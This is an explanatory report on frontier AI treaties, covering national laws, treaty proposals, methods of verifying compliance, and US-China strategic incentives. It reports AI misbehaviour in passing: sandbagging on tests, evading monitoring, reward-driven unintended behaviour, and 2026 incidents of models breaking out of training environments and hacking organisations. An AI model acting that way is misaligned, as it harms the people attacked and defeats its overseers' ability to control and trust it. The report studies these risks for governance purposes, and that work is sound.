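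Kaplan also argued that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage, because a badly designed task can reward a model for unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

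These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A perplexity score depends on the text used for the test, so governments in a treaty would need a common text that no developer had used in training. They would also have to measure loss per character, since models divide text into tokens differently.

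For now, the most practical rule would probably combine training compute, safety tests and perplexity. A developer would register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before starting it. The rule would also cover any model that did badly enough on a safety test, however little compute its training had used. Perplexity could signal that a developer's algorithms had improved enough to justify a lower compute threshold.

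### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act places direct duties on the developers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges the model equally capable. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first report of an incident, depending on the harm.

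California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe specific tests. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

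New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above a revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also starts in 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

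In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who wrote the three state laws, called on the laboratories to negotiate a framework for slowing down together, with independent verification. They said this was needed in addition to government action because AI is advancing faster than governments can act.

### A common core

The four laws overlap enough to supply the first draft of a treaty. Each party could require its large developers to:

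- adopt a safety framework and publish at least a summary of it
- test each model for agreed dangers before release, and during training if it is especially large
- protect the model against theft
- report serious incidents within 72 hours
- protect employees who report dangers

A treaty would have to add a duty for governments to warn one another. Existing laws have developers report to an authority in their own country, so a hospital abroad might not be warned if a model escaped onto the internet. Audits of security and management would be the easiest outside checks to include, because companies in other dangerous industries already undergo them and, as Scholefield and colleagues report, such audits should need less sensitive information than a full examination of a model.

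Large developers that sell in Europe and the United States already have to do much of this, so the extra cost would be modest. But the core would guarantee little safety by itself, because a company could comply with the treaty by publishing a framework that tolerates serious risks and then following it. None of the four laws sets a test score at which every developer must stop.

OpenAI's proposal for American regulation has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that OpenAI specified in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure models, define thresholds or choose assessors. Negotiators could agree on the headings of a standard quite quickly and still face years of work on these details.

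### Certifying countries

The least ambitious of the main treaty proposals would leave regulation to national governments and check whether they do it properly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, a firm would need a licence to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a firm without one. Certified countries would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

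The organisation could belong to the United Nations or be independent, and could even be non-governmental. It might not need a treaty at first, because governments already write standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization into their laws. However, the plan covers only civilian AI. This leaves a large, acknowledged gap, because a government could move a project that breaks the rules into a military laboratory.

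Even for civilian AI, a certificate might show only that a country has passed good laws. Once certified, its government could enforce them weakly against its leading company. The organisation could examine how regulators handle real cases and withdraw the certificate if enforcement falls short. This would work well against a small country that needs access to foreign markets. Withdrawing a certificate from the United States or China would be much harder, because other countries want their products.

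### A conditional treaty

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose goes further, because it would let safety institutes pause the development of an individual model. The institutes, rather than the treaty, would set and revise the FLOP threshold and decide how to count FLOP, and they could add other measures.

Government evaluators would examine a model during its development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. The developer might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated limit. Nuclear regulators already work this way. The US regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of core damage in a new reactor below 1 in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for the escape of an AI model.

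Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, unlike Trager and colleagues' plan. It would make no exception for an international research laboratory, whereas Bilge, Miotti and Wasil would let such a laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds are imperfect and that the science of evaluation is immature. They also accept that governments may not agree to a treaty until the public sees AI as more dangerous, perhaps only after it has caused actual harm.

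The most serious problem is that the treaty depends on evaluating whether models are safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The institutes will stop every large model if they demand proof of safety, but they may approve a dangerous one if they accept weak evidence. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries, but they admit that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions. They expect regulators to rely instead on broader assessments of risk in practice.

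The best reply is that governments will make these decisions anyway, and that evaluators with access to a model will make better ones than officials who rely on the company's word. Even imperfect tests can identify some models that are probably safe, as Righetti argues.

National pride may be harder to overcome than the scientific problems. For security reasons, an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the other parties would have to accept its results. An American institute would in effect vouch for American models to China. China has no single official institute, and several bodies there share this kind of work. Neither government is likely to trust the other's results without some way to check them.

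### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks bans that would apply to models of any size. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Pachocki and several leading Chinese scientists, and so has the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign gives examples of possible bans without endorsing any of them. Governments might prohibit AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, or developers from building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. They might also ban any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

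Another example is a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. This would overlap with a surveillance export treaty, but it would also cover a government's use of its own technology, which an export treaty would not.

The campaign wants a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violators, while an international technical body would check that companies and countries kept to the limits.

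The end-of-2026 deadline was always ambitious, since the call is for an agreement that is in operation by then, with strong enforcement. Its organisers also describe a more modest goal for the same date, that the UN General Assembly or a group of willing states start the process of negotiating one. As of 5 December 2026, states had not concluded a treaty on red lines, and the call that Finland and Norway led in September had not set any red lines.

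The organisers say red lines are practical because they are the least that rival governments can agree on. Critics could answer that governments agree on them only while they remain vague. Almost everyone opposes AI that improves itself without permission, but it is unclear whether a company would break a ban on this if a manager approved a research programme and AI agents then designed the next model by themselves. Requiring a human to approve every step would stop much ordinary research, but the ban would stop very little if one general approval were enough.

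The organisers leave these definitions to scientists and diplomats. They note that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops, and that companies have already written some red lines into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's, for example, requires the company to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. This makes an agreement on a few narrow prohibitions plausible. For most red lines, evaluators would still need capability tests, with all their weaknesses, to find out whether a model had crossed them.

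### Halting development

The most ambitious proposal is an agreement to stop, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

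The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The example model is 90 times over that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The lower threshold is small by current standards. A developer would reach it by training a model with 1 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

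Because better algorithms could make up for limits on compute, the agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could add other powerful states. It might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments had strong protections against misuse.

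Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and computers. In reply to this last worry, they argue that the current race threatens freedom more, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This comparison is fair if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but much weaker if not.

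The whole proposal depends on a similar judgement about risk, because its drawbacks are certain but experts disagree about the danger it would prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, such as those of nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at everything. That is a large share, but most of the researchers gave a lower figure or none. A government that puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a conditional treaty.

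The research ban is the weakest part in practice. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) conceded that checking compliance would be hard. The published version argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews, informants and intelligence agencies could keep track of them. Tracking people may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a government could then hide a project that employs very few people.

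Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would work if governments adopted it at the time of writing, but warned that it might not if they waited. Once a developer has trained a model that can do serious harm, a ban on new training doesn't protect people from existing copies, so governments would also have to control how those copies are used. For this reason, and because the political support does not yet exist, MIRI suggests starting with measures that build confidence and transparency and adding the limits in stages. The early stages would look much like the common core of existing laws, so governments could begin there without first agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

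## Could compliance with a frontier AI standard be verified?

As of December 2026, governments could verify compliance with only part of a frontier AI treaty. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, and satellites can find most very large sites. But no proven method would let a government check what a rival's data centre computed without exposing the developer's secrets. Several research groups think a few years of serious work could produce such a method. Small hidden sites and banned research would remain much harder to find.

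### The four checks

Under most proposals, developers would begin by declaring their large data centres and training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Other governments would still need to establish that:

- the developer declared every large training run on its known computers
- it carried out the required safety tests honestly
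- the model it deployed is the one it tested
- nobody in the country is running a large data centre in secret.

Baker and colleagues divide the task similarly and warn that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a government can build an undeclared one.

One proposal describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own. Three layers use equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If governments used several layers, anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them.

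Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, instead divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, oversight means inspectors and whistleblowers, proof means cryptography, and infrastructure means monitoring devices and secure chips. They regard the three approaches as complementary but caution that some are much more mature than others.

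### Why verification starts with chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware. A developer can copy data and algorithms and hide them on a small drive. But chips take up space, use electricity and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

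To see how much hardware a violation would take, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days. The H100, an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

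10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 45 MW, as much as tens of thousands of homes. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $1 billion, and a project of this size is hard to hide.

It becomes easier to hide if the developer has better chips or more time. The table assumes that a newer chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100 and uses 2 kW:

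| Training compute | Chips | Length of run | Number of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 | 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Newer | 90 days | 12,900 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Newer | 1 year | 3,200 | 6 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | H100 | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | H100 | 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW |

A developer with newer chips and more time therefore needs only a tenth as many chips and about a seventh of the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the 45 MW run would need only about 4 MW after five years, even without better algorithms.

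Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, so this does not prove that they could be trained the same way. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assumes that splitting up a large run will soon reduce efficiency only slightly. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

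### Inspections

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the owner's declaration. They can also install cameras and seals to show whether anyone moves or alters the chips between visits, much as nuclear inspectors do. Governments could begin these checks immediately. The checks would reveal the site's size and layout but need not expose the models inside.

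As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors could instead read the developer's code and training records, but these are among its most valuable secrets.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for verification technology. A government can admit inspectors now to show where its chips are, or it can wait for chips that securely report their own location. Governments that urgently want an agreement could therefore start with intrusive inspections and replace them as better tools become available.

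If two governments cannot agree on how to monitor a group of chips, the simplest substitute is for the owner to unplug them and use a camera to confirm that they stay unplugged. This exposes no secrets and needs no new technology, but the owner loses the use of expensive equipment.

A less costly option is to limit the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a large model, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A finished model runs on far fewer chips, and little more than text has to travel in and out of each group of them. Inspectors could therefore check that an owner had wired its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The owner could still serve customers without showing anyone its code. This check would become less reliable if developers found ways to train large models over slow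 connections.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register would list every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. Manufacturers would enter new chips as they left the factory, and owners would report each sale or move. Registering new chips is practical because few companies make them, but owners would have to declare the millions they already have.

The register would show other governments where a country keeps its computing power, which could help an enemy choose targets. That may be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out.

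Chips could also help confirm their location. A computer at a known place would send the chip a coded question, the chip would sign its answer with a secret key, and the computer would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Repeating this with several computers would narrow the chip's location to a region, but not to a building.

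Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The difficulty is protecting the key, because anyone who extracted it could send correct answers from another machine while the real chip was elsewhere. It is unclear whether existing chips could keep the key from a government that had them in its own laboratory.

### Finding undeclared data centres

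Registers and location checks work only for chips that someone has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many undeclared chips there might be. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

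Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and most of these chips may be in ordinary use at small firms. But a million is about 30 times the number in the 90-day example. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located 15 per cent of the chips, though it searched only for large data centres.

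Satellites can help find large data centres because their cooling equipment is visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and has large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

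Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s and become much harder to find below that. By this measure, satellites would probably find the site in the 90-day example but might miss the one that used newer chips for a year. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government that tried might conceal 10,000 chips or more, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

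Electricity records offer another clue. A data centre draws steady power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and there are already several hundred data centres above 10 MW, perhaps more than a thousand. Investigators can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they would need the host country's cooperation to see electricity records, which could also reveal activity at military sites.

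Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. This is a serious gap, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed.

### Checking what known chips have done

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must determine how the owner used them. One way is to account for the chips' time. The developer declares each job, and the inspectors compare the total with readings from power meters and other sensors. If the chips used far more electricity than the declared jobs required, the declaration is incomplete.

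Sensors expose little about a model, but their readings are imprecise. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the computing at the site in the 90-day example, the remaining 5 per cent would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is five times the limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

Software can also guess the type of computing job from patterns in power use and data traffic. Ansari reports that such programs identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Nobody had systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise its work, which is the case a treaty has to deal with.

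Network monitoring gives inspectors more detail. Devices called network taps copy some of the data passing between computers, which inspectors can compare with what the declared job should have produced. The data may include parts of the model or customers' messages, so both governments would have to examine the devices beforehand and control what information leaves the building. The strongest form of monitoring would record all traffic between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment that connects them.

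Each side might not trust the other's processors to handle these records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The paper treats these recordings as raw evidence that inspectors would still have to analyse, and it does not address undeclared data centres.

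Inspectors could then test a declaration by repeating parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used for each stage. An inspector would choose some stages at random, rerun each from its saved copy with the same data and settings, and check whether the result nearly matches the next saved copy.

This takes surprisingly little computing. Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 stages and falsifies 5 per cent of them. If each repeated stage reliably exposes a false record, an inspector who checks 60 stages will catch at least one with a probability of

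1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The inspector would have repeated only 0.6 per cent of the run. But a developer might design data that makes a false record look genuine, so researchers are working on additional tests. Repeating a run also proves only that the declared training took place, so inspectors still need sensors or other evidence that the chips did nothing else.

Re-running requires the model, the data and the code, so the developer would expose almost everything if the inspector's government could copy them. Harack and colleagues therefore propose doing this in a data centre that both sides have verified. The developer's government could control what leaves the building, and the inspectors could supply and guard the chips. The only information to leave might be a short verdict on whether the records matched.

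### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

Some AI chips already have security features that could help verify compliance. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it, and the chip signs the program's result. An evaluator could use confidential computing to test a model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to its developer.

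Calculating a hash on a secure chip is a promising way to show that a developer deployed the model it tested. A hash is a short code derived from all the numbers in the model, and changing even one number would almost certainly produce a different hash. Inspectors could compare the hash from the safety test with one from a deployed copy, without seeing the model itself. The chip has to be secure because a developer that controlled the software calculating the hash could report the one from the safety test whatever model it had deployed.

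Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Supporters argued in Lawfare that governments could use the same approach at scale today. That may be true when a regulator tests a company that broadly wants to cooperate, but it is much less clear that the chips it relies on would withstand a government that had months to take them apart.

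The record of hardware security so far is discouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and a rival's related technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing just 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

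An alternative is to put a separate monitoring processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that destroys secret keys or disables the chip if someone opens it. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips and design them for security rather than speed. Ansari thinks such equipment only has to make tampering evident, as nuclear seals do, because inspectors can investigate a broken seal. That is easier than building a device nobody can break into.

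The monitoring processor could also stop a chip from working without a valid licence. This would help enforce a treaty, but it would let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's data centres. Some designers suggest requiring approval from a majority of governments, or from all of them. Many states would probably still object to a foreign-controlled switch in their computers.

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, says that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that an event happened while revealing nothing about a model's data or weights. This is correct for narrow claims, but such a proof for the training of a frontier model would require an impractical amount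 of computation, and researchers have yet to develop secure and efficient alternatives.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large violation would require many people to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for one of its Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question employees at a plant. To protect trade secrets, the parties could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions, such as whether the employee knows of an undeclared training run. Interviews need no new technology, but they cannot prove that nothing is hidden, because employees may hide things out of loyalty or fear, or give rehearsed answers.

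To encourage whistleblowers to come forward, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in a secret government project would risk far more than their career, so the paper also suggests offering asylum to the informant's family. Regular private meetings between inspectors and staff would give potential whistleblowers a chance to speak without attracting attention.

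Intelligence agencies can look for violations without another government's consent, using informants, intercepted messages and financial records. Smaller countries may have to rely on what larger ones tell them. An agency may not want to reveal its sources, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

All these methods will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, but a secret project would still need some people, such as those who build the data centre and those who give the orders.

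### How long the work would take

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design each method and put it into use:

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite images, interviews and informants | Less than 1 year |
| Limits on connections, using networking equipment | 1–2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years |
| Timed location checks | 2–4 years |
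| Re-running parts of a training run | 1–5 years |
| Sealed monitoring processors | 2–5 years |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | 1–6 years |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. Work has moved slowly without that urgency, and the technical methods were still at the pilot stage in 2026.

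In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of NVIDIA chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification tools on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including failures. These experiments are sensible, but a treaty would need equipment that works across thousands of racks and withstands attacks by a national intelligence agency.

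Harack and colleagues found in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but thought five years of serious effort would make this possible. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on weapons that use AI, because these weapons move around and armed forces guard them closely.

Features that require new chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure on-chip meter that counts the chip's operations, then another four years before enough data centres had the new chips. That makes five and a half to eight years. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in the meantime, which would make it harder to get the feature into every chip.

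Money and political attention could speed up this work. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Some preparation would be useful even without a treaty, because governments could use the same tools to check domestic companies.

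### Which rules are easiest to verify?

A high compute cap is the easiest rule to verify. The number of chips and the time available physically limit how much training a developer can do, so inspectors do not need to understand the model's capabilities. They could begin with chip counts, limits on connections and searches for large hidden sites.

Compliance becomes harder to verify as the compute cap falls. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days. Satellites would probably miss a cluster that small, and at a large declared site the run could fall within the measurement error. Governments that set a low cap to stay ahead of better algorithms would therefore find it harder to check others' compliance.

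If a developer cooperates, evaluators can already verify part of a testing duty by running an agreed test on a particular model and recording its hash. To show that the developer has no other, untested model, they would need nearly everything required to verify a compute cap. They would also have to repeat the check after each significant update, because further training changes the model and its hash.

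Even a perfectly monitored test may give the wrong result. A model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and existing tests miss many dangers. Inspectors might therefore verify that a developer had followed the rule exactly and still allow a dangerous model to be released. A testing duty is easier to start verifying than a low compute cap, but complying with it gives less assurance of safety.

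A ban on a kind of research is the hardest of these rules to verify. Scher cites a study of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Under the assumptions above, eight H100s draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. No known method could find every such group of chips in the world.

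Inspectors might detect the later stages of the research more easily. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more computing power. A ban could therefore slow progress even if inspectors missed the first experiments. But inspectors might not learn of a discovery until its inventors had shared it.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, most of which depend on watching people and organisations. Full-time inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could submit research plans for approval, and an AI system could read their code and report only suspected violations. But the inspectors would have to make sure companies showed the system all their code and had not found a way to deceive it.

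Some other options, including lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers, would intrude heavily on people who had done nothing wrong. A treaty with a research ban would need to define the forbidden work narrowly and require independent approval for searches.

Deterrence might achieve more than detection. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher calls this figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government's own secret project.

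## Why would the United States and China join, or stay out?

As of 5 December 2026, neither the United States nor China has offered to accept binding limits on its frontier models. The US president publicly rejects global rules on AI, while China's president calls for coordination without saying what China would give up. Whether a treaty could suit both countries depends on how likely each is to catch the other cheating and whether they think a state that raced ahead alone would endanger itself.

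### The strategic problem in numbers

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers or let them race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two governments. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States 0, China 5 |
| **United States races** | United States 5, China 0 | 1 each |

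If neither government can check on the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A government that races scores 5 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival also races. Both therefore race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both held back.

Now suppose the two governments sign a treaty, and each has a chance *d* of catching the other if it cheats. A government that catches its rival starts racing too, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 5. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore

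5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d

Restraint yields 3 and cheating yields an average of 5 − 4*d*, where *d* is the probability that cheating is detected early enough for the other side to respond. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least one half. Based on the evidence about verification, governments could perhaps reach that probability for very large training runs, but not for a ban on small experiments.

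One half is also the minimum, because it assumes each government is certain the other intends to comply. If the rival cheats, a restrained government gets a payoff of 1 when it notices and 0 when it doesn't. A government with doubts will therefore want better monitoring before it restrains itself.

The problem changes if a government endangers itself by racing while its rival holds back, perhaps because its developers skip tests and lose control of a system. Suppose this danger cuts the payoff from undetected cheating from 5 to 2. Each government then does better to hold back if its rival does, even without monitoring, because the payoff from mutual restraint is 3. But racing is still the best reply to racing, so a government that doesn't trust its rival to hold back will race too.

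The next table shows how confident a government must be that its rival will comply before restraint becomes the better choice:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Confidence needed if cheating pays 5 | Confidence needed if cheating pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Restraint never pays | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 20% | 13% |

Monitoring helps in both cases, but a government that fears its own AI can accept much weaker monitoring than one that doesn't.

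### Which beliefs lead to which game

A government is in the prisoner's dilemma if it believes that very capable AI will be controllable and will give its owner a decisive advantage. If it thinks its own developers might lose control, it faces the trust problem instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Someone who holds that view sees no gain from racing, even if the other side races.

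A government may also reject any treaty if it thinks that AI is fairly safe and that it will win an open race. If it values an open race at 2.5 rather than 1, it needs at least an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat for restraint to be worthwhile. If it values the race at 4, it prefers the race to the agreement, so no inspections would persuade it.

The two governments may disagree about how dangerous AI is. An American administration that feared losing control of its own models could still refuse to slow down if it thought China's leaders saw only the advantage of leading in AI. Both governments therefore need to believe that AI is dangerous, and each needs to be able to see that the other believes it.

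Events in 2026 gave both governments some reason to fear their own developers' systems. Dylan Welch lists them in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Testers later caught Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acting outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. After these incidents, the trust problem describes the situation more realistically than it did a year earlier. But they fell far short of a catastrophe, so a leader could conclude that companies can find and fix such problems.

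### What the American president says

President Donald Trump seems to have drawn roughly that conclusion. On 19 November 2026, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). In the same speech, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). He had told the UN General Assembly much the same in September.

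Trump's main objection to AI regulation is competition. He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He also says that the United States is ahead. These statements suggest that his government places a high value on an open race, and governments that do so are the hardest to bring into a treaty.

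Treasury secretary Scott Bessent adds a security argument. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A lead would help against that danger, because stronger models can find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them, but it would not help against an American model that escaped from its laboratory.

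On 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that existing law enforcement was enough protection: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) sets this beside Bessent's proposal that same week that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The proposal became the channel that both governments announced two days later.

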